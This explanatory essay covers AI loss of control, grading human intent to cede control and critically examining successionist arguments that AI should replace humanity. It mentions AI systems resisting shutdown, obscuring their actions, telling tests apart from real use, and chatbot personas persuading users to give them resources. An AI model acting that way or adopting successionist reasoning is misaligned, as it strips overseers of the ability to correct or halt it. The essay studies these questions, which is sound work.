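# Why some people would give up control of powerful AI, and why others underestimate the danger

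## Loss of control and the degrees of intent behind it

In artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control is a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this concern in the early decades of computing. Today it centres on general-purpose AI systems, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and on AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. Some experts think loss of control could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, while others consider the scenario implausible.

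Most writing on loss of control is about accidents, in which an AI system does something nobody asked for and nobody can stop it. But people can also bring about loss of control. Someone may want an AI system to escape human control, may accept that danger for the sake of something else, or may sincerely believe the danger is too small to worry about. Very different precautions would help in each case, even though the consequences can be identical.

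### What it means to lose control

Much of the vocabulary comes from two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first edition (Bengio, 2025) defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. It said people have lost control once systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) replaced that last phrase with the condition that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A case can therefore now count as loss of control even when there is a clear way to regain it, if doing so would be extremely costly.

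Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active kind, the AI system itself undermines human control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition encourages this, since a company that keeps people involved in every decision may fall behind one that does not. Bengio linked the passive kind to research on automation bias, the habit of relying on automated advice and discounting evidence against it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues describe, people working on an annotation task were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favorable view of AI. However,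 the 2026 edition mentions passive loss of control only in a footnote, with some similar scenarios in a chapter on human autonomy.

Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. It can arise without anyone making an obvious mistake. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a video game; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Misalignment is the cause most often suggested for active loss of control, but the system need not be misaligned with everyone. A system that resists shutdown because its user told it to is doing what that user wants, though it is misaligned with everyone else.

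Ceding control means giving an AI system authority or freedom of action that people either intend not to take back or cannot take back. It can be a dramatic act by one person, but it can also happen when a pensions office lets a system run its payments and finds ten years later that none of its staff could do the work without it.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reviewed 130 works and found that their definitions of loss of control varied widely. Some covered failures that already happen, while others covered only superintelligent machines. The researchers extracted 12 concrete scenarios, compared them by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, and then defined three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but stays below the economic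 threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and means human extinction. The 2026 wording, "extremely costly or impossible", covers the strict degree and the worse end of the bounded one.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a more basic complaint in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, which is that even people who write at length about losing control seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who cannot cook, they point out, stays hungry after a great harvest. Control in this sense comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody, so one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it. It also differs from control over AI. Humanity might keep getting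 what it cares about without directing the AI systems that supply it, or might stop getting it because of disruption alone, with no AI system gaining any power. People who favour handing decisions to trustworthy machines will like the first possibility. But the definition is so broad that, as Chin and colleagues accept, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. That makes their concept a poor guide to irrecoverable loss of control.

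### Loss of control on purpose

Bengio split active loss of control into two kinds, according to whether anyone had designed or instructed the system to undermine control. Researchers have given the unintentional kind the most attention. The intentional kind got one paragraph in 2025, which listed three possible motives. The first is the ethical view that humanity should cede control to superior AI systems, which Richard Sutton, a founder of modern machine learning, has defended. The second is a desire to cause harm. The third is a desire to protect an AI system's operation from outside interference, which someone could have because they care about the system or merely because they want it to keep working for them.

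In the same paragraph, Bengio wrote that where technical and institutional safeguards are too weak, a single motivated person with a "sufficiently capable" AI system might hand control to it simply by telling it to resist interference and ignore later requests. He cited no study for this, and the claim depends heavily on "sufficiently capable", since the chapter also reports that experts agreed the systems of the time posed no meaningful risk of active loss of control. The claim is still plausible, because a system that can resist people and also follows instructions will presumably follow an instruction to resist them, unless someone has taken care to prevent it.

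According to the 2025 account, researchers had done little work on safeguards against intentional loss of control, and there was limited evidence about how many actors would want to cause it. These gaps are worse together. If one person is enough to cause loss of control, even a very rare motive is dangerous once many people have the means. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a capable enough system, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wanting to give up control to it. The probability that at least one wants to is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. These inputs are invented, and the evidence available then was too limited to supply real ones.

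A year later Bengio and colleagues rewrote the passage. They kept malicious intent and the belief that reducing human control over AI systems is desirable. They replaced the separate item about shielding a system from interference with a more specific motive: as people form stronger emotional attachments to AI systems, some may seek to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. They cite in support a study of companionship with the chatbot Replika and a paper by Caviola, Sebo and Birch on what society will think about AI consciousness.

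Some people do form this kind of attachment. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15 per cent of the people who use the chatbot in a given week. That is about a million people if ChatGPT has roughly 700 million weekly users, as Bengio and colleagues assume. But being attached to a chatbot doesn't imply wanting to free it from restrictions, much less being able to. In a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, the most common reasons for continuing to use them were enjoyment and curiosity about chatbots.

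The rewritten passage omits the sentences about the single motivated person and the shortage of work on safeguards. The omissions don't show that anyone had refuted the claim or fixed the shortage. Bengio and colleagues admit significant uncertainty about more than they did before. They do not know how common the motives are, or whether people who have them could direct future AI systems to undermine control. The 2025 warning about one person has therefore become an open question. They also judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. They made that judgement before break-ins by AI agents under test were disclosed in mid-2026.

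### A scale of intent

The split between intentional and unintentional loss of control depends on what somebody told the system to do. It leaves out a person who gives no such instruction but releases the system knowing that it may escape. Yet Bengio and colleagues include such decisions in their conditions for loss of control. In their account, a system needs the capability and the propensity to undermine control, but it also needs an environment that gives it the opportunity, and people choose that environment under economic and strategic pressure. Apollo Research describes a path on which developers and deployers put highly capable systems into high-stakes settings, "perhaps underestimating risk or prioritizing short-term gains". Criminal law has different names for these two states of mind.

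The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute wrote for US legislatures, has four grades of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists them from most to least culpable and explains that they were meant to replace older terms such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. The Code is not itself law, but it has had wide influence. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviewed twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show that influence, and the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a statute in force, uses the same four terms. This report uses these grades to tell states of mind apart and does not suggest that releasing an AI system is a crime.

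Suppose five people who never meet each release a copy of the same dangerous AI system, and each copy permanently passes out of everyone's control.

The believer thinks that AI should replace humanity, and releases the system to bring this about. Under the Code, a person acts purposely towards a result when it is his "conscious object" to cause it. The definition doesn't depend on the odds of success, so a believer who gave the plan one chance in a hundred would still be acting purposely.

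A buyer will pay the seller a fortune to release the system. The seller is sure that humans will lose control of it, but he has no wish for that and would be just as content if it stayed under control. His state of mind is knowledge, the awareness that one's conduct is "practically certain" to cause the result. A simple way to tell him from the believer is to ask how each would feel if nothing happened, since the believer would have failed but the seller would still have his money.

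The racer puts the danger at one in ten and goes ahead because a competitor is about to release something similar. A person is reckless when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that grossly deviates from what a law-abiding person would do in his situation. So whether the racer is reckless depends on whether the risk was justified, not just on its probability. He will argue that it was justified because the competitor is less careful or the benefits are enormous. If he is right, he is not reckless even though the risk turned out badly, just as a surgeon is not reckless when a justified operation fails.

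Any ordinary test would have revealed the danger, but the founder was busy with the launch and never thought to check. A person is negligent when she should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and her failure to see it grossly deviates from the care a reasonable person would take. That standard is disputed in this field because expert opinion on loss of control ranges from "implausible" to "likely". The Code also treats a person as knowing a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it does not. A founder who strongly suspected that the system was dangerous, and skipped the test to avoid finding out, would rank well above negligence on the scale of intent.

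The tester did check. She ran the evaluations, brought in outsiders and concluded on good evidence that the system was safe, but she was wrong. Under the Code, a belief is reasonable if the person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding it, and a mistake is a defence when it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. A reasonable mistake is therefore not a fault. The tester's situation is also realistic. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Her excuse weakens once everyone in the field knows about this problem, and a developer who then relies only on a clean test result begins to resemble the founder.

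All five releases ended the same way. The believer and the seller both expected harm, but only the believer wanted it. The racer, like the seller, wanted something else, but was less sure that harm would follow. The founder and the tester expected no harm, though only the tester had good reason for her confidence. The law usually draws the line between crime and misfortune between the racer and the founder, because under the Code recklessness is enough when a statute specifies no grade of intent, and negligence is not. Other distinctions matter more for prevention. Better evidence of danger would have stopped the tester, and might have stopped the founder if someone had made her read it. It would not have stopped the seller, who already knew the danger, and it would have encouraged the believer.

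Real motives fit the scale less neatly than invented ones because a person can have different states of mind towards different parts of the same act. The Code allows for this by grading state of mind separately for each element of an offence. Someone who frees an AI system because she thinks it is suffering acts with purpose towards the escape. If people then die, she may have been reckless about the deaths, having considered the possibility and dismissed it; negligent, having never considered it; or without fault, having had good grounds to think it remote.

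Under the Code, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. Some people would give AI systems the final say over major decisions only once those systems had proved trustworthy, and they would argue that this condition removes the harm. Their critics doubt that anyone could ever verify that the systems were trustworthy.

### Wilful indifference and criminal use

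*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) makes a related division. To classify societal-scale AI risks without gaps, it borrows a method from safety engineers, who analyse failures with a tree of conditions whose branches together cover every case. The tree starts with whether a unified group, such as a company or a military, is primarily accountable for the technology. If no such group exists, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility. If one does, the category depends on what the technology's creators expected and intended. The harm was "bigger than expected" if they did not expect a major impact on society, and "worse than expected" if they expected a major impact but no substantial risk. Harm they anticipated but did not intend falls under wilful indifference, and harm they intended falls under weaponisation, by criminals or by states.

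Critch and Russell illustrate wilful indifference with a fictional company, X-corp, whose automated testing system finds that it can gain users by causing them to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One of them manages to bring in outside auditors, who cannot understand the opaque system and find no fault. No regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and the company goes on growing and harming its users. Nobody at X-corp set out to hurt anyone, unlike a terrorist who repurposes a delivery drone to carry explosives, so the remedies differ. Critch and Russell propose audits, industry norms and interpretable systems to counter indifference, and tamper-resistant tools to counter criminals.

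The tree makes fewer distinctions than the Code between the middle degrees of intent. It counts both the seller and the racer as wilfully indifferent, though one was certain of disaster and the other gave it one chance in ten. It also groups the founder with the tester, because its branches depend on what the creators expected, not on what they ought to have expected. The believer is hardest to place. He would say he doesn't intend harm, because he thinks the outcome is good, and that answer groups him with people who don't care about the outcome, even though he cares about it most. These are not great defects in a scheme meant to show where risks arise and which policies might help, but they do mean that the tree cannot measure blame.

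Diffusion of responsibility covers cases that the five people do not. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, companies automate their management one after another because fully automated rivals are faster and cheaper. Eventually a self-contained web of these companies runs without human input, and people cannot agree on when or how to stop it. This closely fits passive loss of control, and there is no single person whose intent could be graded. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Critch and Russell's scheme does not include the number of people involved in a catastrophe as a variable, and that they do not explicitly consider omnicide, the killing of all or most of humanity. The number of people involved is worth including if a single motivated person might be enough to cause such a catastrophe.

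The table lists the main motives for giving up control of AI or risking its loss. A "knowing risk-taker" knows about the danger without knowing that loss of control will result, so they usually count as reckless under the Code.

| Motive | What the person wants | What the person believes about the danger | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successionism | AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, or no resistance if it does | Human loss of control is good, or nothing to resist | Purpose, where the person acts to bring it about |
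| Freeing AI for its own sake | An end to restrictions on a system that may have interests | Varies; often secondary to the AI's welfare | Purpose towards the release; anything from knowledge to reasonable error towards harm to people |
| Handover to trusted AI | Better decisions than people make | Small once the system has proved trustworthy | Purpose towards ceding control; negligence or reasonable error if the trust is misplaced |
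| Mass harm (the omnicidal actor) | The death of all or most people | Real, and welcome | Purpose |
| Going ahead despite the risk (the knowing risk-taker) | Profit, influence, scientific success, or to arrive before someone worse | Serious, and unwanted | Recklessness; knowledge if disaster is practically certain; no fault if the risk is justified |
| Judging the risk small (the risk sceptic) | The benefits of AI | Small or remote | Negligence or reasonable error if wrong; no error if right |

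## People who want AI to succeed humanity

Successionism is the wish or willingness to see AI take humanity's place. Scientists have defended it in print for almost forty years. Successionists are the closest real-life match for the believer who frees a dangerous AI system because he wants it to take over, but few of them talk about freeing anything, and they don't all want the same future. In some of these futures, humans die out. In others, they copy their minds into machines, merge with machines, or stay on Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy.

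### From *Mind Children* to a symposium in New York

Successionists still describe intelligent machines as humanity's children, an image supplied by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that culture already evolves much faster than genes do, and that intelligent machines would eventually carry it on without us. He did not consider this a defeat, and in a passage quoted by Jan Kulveit (2025) in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he calls future machines our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form". Moravec also imagined that individuals could join the machines through a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain one layer at a time, simulates each layer on a computer and removes the tissue, until the whole mind runs on the computer.

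Hugo de Garis spent much of the 1990s trying to evolve artificial brains in electronic hardware. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a conflict over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects vastly more capable than people. The "Cosmists" would want to build them even at the risk of human extinction, and the "Terrans" would go to war to stop them. De Garis thought the war could kill billions, but he sided with the Cosmists, with misgivings, because he thought never building such minds would be a cosmic tragedy.

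Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, holds a milder view that is mostly a forecast. He has told interviewers that humanity is a stepping stone towards greater complexity and should be content with that role. He expects AI systems to spread through space, where most of the material and energy is, and sees little reason for them to fight humans over the Earth.

A leader of a large company may have held this view by 2015. Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), quotes a Business Insider report that at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday celebration, Google's cofounder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page described digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. These are other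 people's recollections of an argument at a party, so they are weak evidence of Page's detailed views.

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. David A. Price interviewed him for a Wall Street Journal essay about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". According to Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Sutton told Price that there is nothing sacred about humanity and that we might one day stop being the most interesting part of the universe. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK." Landymore's headline goes well beyond this, because Sutton did not say that people were holding the universe back.

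Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor" to humanity. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape US policy, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

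Vox's reporter could name only the keynote speakers, but she described some conversations over drinks afterwards. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI models had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. A biologist wanted to merge humans with AI. He proposed letting an AI system work out how, then taking it "off the leash" so it could control its own evolution and, through it, ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through. Others were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve the human species and hope to keep some version of it going. Not everyone accepted the word "successionist".

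Vox concluded that the view is becoming highly influential, but the evidence is mixed. Attending a symposium doesn't prove agreement, as Carson's speech shows. Vox also lists prominent admirers of effective accelerationism, the Silicon Valley form of the view that people should speed up technological development and not steer it. Someone can want faster development without wanting AI to replace anybody. The list includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, but in a passage of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that Kulveit quotes, he wrote that people "will always be the masters of technology", which is close to the opposite of successionism. It also includes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, because he posted "you cannot outaccelerate me" to the movement's founder, but that is a boast about speed and doesn't show that he wants AI to replace people.

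### Which machines may take over

Moravec, Page and Sutton seem content with any successor that is more intelligent than people. They appear to assume that a greater intelligence would also do things worth doing.

Alexander tests this assumption with two stories. In the optimistic one, AI systems have recognisable hopes and quarrels, build monuments, make art that we could not understand, and remember their human ancestors fondly as they settle the galaxy. In the pessimistic one, a machine whose only goal is making paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It has no experiences, makes no art, and does science only when that helps it make more paperclips. The AIs in both stories are far more intelligent than people, so intelligence alone cannot explain why the first future is attractive. Someone who would accept any successor must either welcome the second future too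 or believe that no such machine could come about.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, discussed that belief in *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018). He wrote that many people agree it would be terrible to leave the universe to a paperclip maximiser, but think it unrealistic that an advanced AI would want anything so dull. He disagreed. He considered which AI systems would be good successors to be a major unsolved problem in ethics. A good successor is one to which we could reasonably give control of the future instead of keeping it ourselves. He did not rule out that some AI systems with values unlike ours would qualify, and he saw building one as a possible plan B if we fail to align AI with human values.

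Faggella accepts the need for criteria. A worthy successor, as he defines it, is an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly prefer it to humanity as the one to determine the future of life. It must meet two main conditions:

- It is conscious, with experiences at least as rich and valuable as ours.
- It keeps expanding its own powers and possibilities, a quality he calls autopoiesis, or self-making.

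The first condition excludes a brilliant machine that feels nothing, and the second excludes a blissful one that never changes. At the symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch carrying it, and asked whether we are the best carrier.

These conditions exclude the paperclip maximiser if it is unconscious. But nobody has an accepted test for consciousness in machines, so no one could confirm that a candidate met the first condition. The second condition doesn't specify which possibilities are worth having, so a conquering empire could meet it by expanding its powers.

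Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, thought that nobody should choose what succeeds humanity. He treated capitalism and artificial intelligence as a single self-reinforcing process, in which markets pay for machines that help to build better machines, with people as temporary material. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in the essay *Meltdown*. On this view, nobody is in a position to pick a worthy successor, and attempts to steer the process only slow it down.

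Effective accelerationism (e/acc) keeps much of this structure without the pessimism. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the movement in 2022 under the pseudonym Based Beff Jezos. Vox quotes him describing it as a "meta-religion" about having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. According to Verdon, the best we can do is help by developing AI as fast as possible. In a press report, Alexander found a statement from an e/acc website professing "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

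Verdon appeals to thermodynamics in support. In notes that Kulveit reproduces, he cites the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter under a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself to absorb more of it. He concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy. The exponential comes from a real theorem. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, take the probability of a microscopic sequence of events and divide it by the probability of the same sequence running backwards. The ratio is

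exp(Q / kT),

where Q is the heat the system gives off along the way and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that gives off a lot of heat is therefore very unlikely to reverse itself.

But this compares a process with its own reversal. It doesn't rank all possible futures by how much energy they use, or imply that intelligence wins. Even a correct ranking would only show which futures are probable, and probable futures can be bad. If producing entropy made things good, a forest fire would be better than a forest, and an AI that turned everything into paperclips would be a good outcome.

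A more modest argument for e/acc doesn't rely on physics. Evolution and markets have produced many good things that nobody planned, so perhaps unplanned development will continue to do so. This argument deserves some weight. However, throughout human history people have often noticed harm and corrected it, and a process that replaces people would remove those who make the corrections. Evolution before humans had nobody to correct it, and most of the species it produced are extinct.

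### AI systems as humanity's children

Moravec's image of mind children contains an argument, which Sutton makes most directly. It runs roughly like this:

1. Good parents do not try to control their children for ever, and are glad when the children surpass them and inherit the world.
2. AI systems are humanity's children, since we make them and they learn from us.
3. So we should not try to control AI systems for ever, and should be glad when they surpass us and inherit the world.

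Sutton asked Price whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing. Nobody would, but parents can do without one because no child is able to kill everyone, and because courts and police can restrain adults who become dangerous. If a single person could grow up to be stronger than all the governments in the world, people would be much more interested in having such a button.

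The second premise has a bigger problem, which is that parents can be fairly relaxed about how their children turn out only because children are born with much of what their parents value. A baby's human brain already has the beginnings of attachment, pain, curiosity and shame. An AI system's tendencies depend on how it was trained, and training can go wrong in ways that no parent has had to think about, as with the agent that ignored the coin it was supposed to collect. Christiano suggested that it would be just as accurate to compare AI systems to corporations, since we create those too and they also learn from us. Someone who imagines our artificial children spreading through the galaxy and making strange art should also imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the same in pursuit of a strange version of profit. Christiano thought neither comparison was accurate, and used the second to show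 that a crude analogy can't settle the question.

Humans already have children. Kulveit observes that most people want those children to inherit the future, and that succession would deny them this. Parents who adopt a second child don't normally disinherit the first. So even if AI systems are our children in the relevant sense, the analogy supports giving them a share of the future, not all of it.

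The claim that survives is that if an AI system can suffer, its makers have a duty to care for it, as parents do for their children. But Christiano distinguished between a being that deserves compassion and one that would be a good successor, and even a person with the strongest case for kind treatment may be someone you would never put in charge of the world.

### Favouring humans as a prejudice

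Page's word "specieist" comes from the animal welfare movement. Philosophers use "speciesism", by analogy with racism and sexism, for unjustified favouritism towards one's own species. Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. It is wrong to favour some beings over others because of a difference that has no moral importance, such as skin colour.
2. Whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon has no moral importance, and neither does belonging to the species *Homo sapiens*.
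3. So it is wrong to favour humans over AI systems that have the same morally important capacities.

Many people who oppose succession could accept all three lines. If an AI system can suffer, its suffering matters, and "it's only a machine" would be a poor reason to ignore it. But it doesn't follow that humans ought to make way for AI, which successionists also need to conclude. Opponents of racism, similarly, do not conclude that one people should make room for another that is cleverer or happier.

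Alexander imagines a fleet of aliens on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. He bets that even Page would want humanity to use any trick it could find to defeat them. He answers the question of whether this is speciesist by asking whether it was racist of Native Americans to not want English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the rights to life, liberty and property settle the question, and that aliens who violate them by trying to kill us are not as superior as they suppose. By the same reasoning, he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI systems that did not want to replace us by force.

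This is a good argument against violent replacement, but it doesn't address peaceful replacement. The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and wise aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought that a human who agreed to help them would have misunderstood something about ethics, and that we should ask that person whose side they are on. He argued that the universe has no point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. We care about human beings from our own point of view, and we need no outside justification for doing so. Vox's reporter replies similarly to Faggella that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves.

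A racist could also appeal to partiality to defend favouring his own race, so partiality needs limits. We know roughly what they are from family life. A father may save his own child from a fire before saving a stranger's, but he may not steal a stranger's kidney for her. Within the same limits, partiality towards humans would not excuse cruelty to AI systems that can suffer, but it would allow people to go on existing and to hand the world to their descendants. Successionists ask people to give up both, so even this limited partiality is enough to answer them.

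Faggella sometimes defends replacement instead by arguing that the successor would rank above humans. Kulveit quotes him describing a successor "above man as man is above rodents". This is an odd comparison to find reassuring. Even people who accept how humans treat rodents don't expect rodents to help, so the comparison gives humans little reason to help a successor replace them.

### Better minds and more value

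The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the strictest argument for succession in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). His argument rests only on what we owe to future generations, not on family feeling or cosmic destiny. He begins with a principle that most people accept, that we should not make ourselves a little better off if doing so would harm people in the future far more. This is why it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own economic gain.

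The principle leads to a famous puzzle. A big change in climate policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people who suffer from global warming in 2200 would never have been born under a cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, the dirty policy has not made any of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. We seem to have duties about how well future generations live, whoever they turn out to be.

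Shiller then argues that such duties work in both directions. If we must not choose a future with less well-being over one with more, it is hard to see why we could ignore a future with more well-being than the one we were going to have. He considers several ways to separate the two duties, including the common idea that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and finds none convincing. He also points out that almost every large policy does both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything. From this he gets his Future Beneficence Principle, the fifth premise below.

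1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out the human defects that make life worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. The land, energy, materials and effort that keep humans alive would produce much more well-being if we spent them on these creatures.
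4. Humanity could come to an end at a comparatively small cost to the people alive at the time.
5. When a modest sacrifice on our part would make life far better for future generations, we ought to make it, even if different individuals come to exist as a result.
6. So, once we can design such creatures, we should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to them.

Shiller would have artificial creatures replace humanity, but he rules out force against the wishes of living people and does not want anyone to commit suicide. Humanity would end as generations became smaller or parents chose to have artificial children, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He would not bar anyone from having natural children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". In a footnote, he adds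 that he finds it about as plausible that we should also end all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures. Some readers will take the footnote as evidence that something is wrong with his premises.

Shiller answers the objection that imperfection makes life better because a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. He agrees that overcoming difficulties is part of living well, but replies that we could design artificial creatures to have difficulties too. This seems right, but his argument depends on artificial lives being much better than human ones. The more limits and chances of failure a good life requires, the less a well-designed artificial life will differ from a fortunate human one.

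The first premise carries the most risk. Shiller says he cannot properly defend machine consciousness in one paper, and offers a short argument for it. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, we could combine them into a creature that acts as we do for the same reasons, and it would be strange to deny that it has experiences. This is persuasive for a machine that copies the workings of a brain, but much less so for a system that produces human-like behaviour by some other route, as today's language models do. Alexander worries that only a tiny fraction of the useful ways to process information may involve consciousness. In that case we could replace ourselves with something brilliant that has no inner life, which he thinks might be a total loss.

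Alexander also doubts whether a successor would have individuality or an interest in art and music. He would be happier with many distinct individuals than with one enormous mind. Today's models run as millions of copies, but it isn't obvious whether many copies working together would be more like a nation or a hive. He also argues that any goal produces some kinds of curiosity, so even a paperclip maximiser would study physics. But art and music may come from human peculiarities, such as the wish to impress one another, and ruthless optimisation for a particular goal might remove those peculiarities. A committed successionist could answer that other minds will have peculiarities of their own. That may be so, but someone would have to want them and protect them during training.

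The third premise assumes that humans take up resources that matter to the total. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered a division in which artificial minds that gain far more from resources than we do receive 99.99 per cent of them and humans receive 0.01 per cent. Someone who wants only to maximise total well-being should find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the artificial minds everything, so human extinction would add almost nothing. Humans could also do very well, because an economy full of such minds would be so rich that a tiny share would be a fortune. This reply works best if AI can use the resources of space and is weaker if everyone has to share the Earth, which is the case Shiller had in mind. Even then, the argument would support a smaller human population, not necessarily extinction.

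On the fourth premise, Shiller may underestimate how much a comfortable end would harm living people. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do now, from medical research to planting trees, gets its point from our expectation that others will come after us. He thought that if humanity became infertile, many of our projects would lose their appeal even though nobody would die early. Shiller can answer that in his scenario somebody does come after us. That answer depends on whether people would accept artificial creatures as the ones who carry on their projects, and their attitudes might change with time. If most people would not accept them, the harm is large and replacement is no longer justified by Shiller's own principle.

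Some of the people at Faggella's symposium hoped to avoid the choice by merging with AI. Alexander thinks this will not happen by default. He says people have never merged with swords, cars or laptops, even when it was surgically possible. That is slightly too strong, since people do live with pacemakers and cochlear implants. But those devices restore an ordinary human function, and keeping up with a superintelligent machine would mean rewriting so much of the brain that it is unclear in what sense it would still be yours. The history of chess suggests that the partnership would not last anyway. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program on its own, but now the human adds nothing.

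### Getting the AI one wanted

All of these arguments describe an imagined machine, which may be quite different from the one companies actually build. Kulveit thinks that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession could one day be good, then behave as though they had shown that the kinds we are likely to get are good. Alexander similarly argues that the sort of AI he would be comfortable leaving the future to will not appear by default, and that creating one would take the same work as learning to trust it with decisions about humanity's fate.

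Kulveit doubts that people could even recognise a worthy successor. He notes that some personas of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, have already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, without showing much sign of progress in moral philosophy. A more capable system will presumably be more persuasive, whether or not it is more worthy. So if a machine's account of its inner life deeply moves a successionist, his reaction shows only that the machine can persuade him.

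Someone who doubts that a successor would be worthy may still favour replacement if they think a worthy one would be valuable enough. For example, they might value the human future at 1, a worthy successor's future at 10, and an unworthy successor's future at 0. If the chance of getting a worthy successor is 20 per cent, replacement has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the value of keeping humans. Someone who believed these numbers and cared only about expected value would choose replacement.

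But humanity could also wait. Suppose that 500 years of careful work would raise the chance of a worthy successor from 20 to 80 per cent. The expected value of replacement would then rise from 2 to 8. If the future lasts ten million years, the delay takes up only 0.005 per cent of it. The numbers are made up, but the conclusion would hold even if they changed a lot, because the future is long and extinction is permanent. Kulveit similarly argues for waiting because humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and a wiser humanity would be better able to decide about succession. This argument requires no special loyalty to human beings. A successionist could object that humanity may destroy itself during the delay, or that someone less careful will build an unworthy AI first, and the case for waiting does depend on whether restraint is possible.

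These objections have no force against the purest forms of accelerationism, which hold that whatever outcompetes us is good by definition. Someone who believes this has given up any standard by which the AI that replaces us could be the wrong one.

### Why the idea spreads among people who build AI

Qureshi (2026) interviewed the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has reported on the beliefs of people in San Francisco's AI industry. Sun found many motives there, including sincere optimism about humanity, fear of ending up in a permanent underclass, and the belief that they are building humanity's worthy successor. Kulveit, who works on AI safety, has tried to explain why this last belief spreads.

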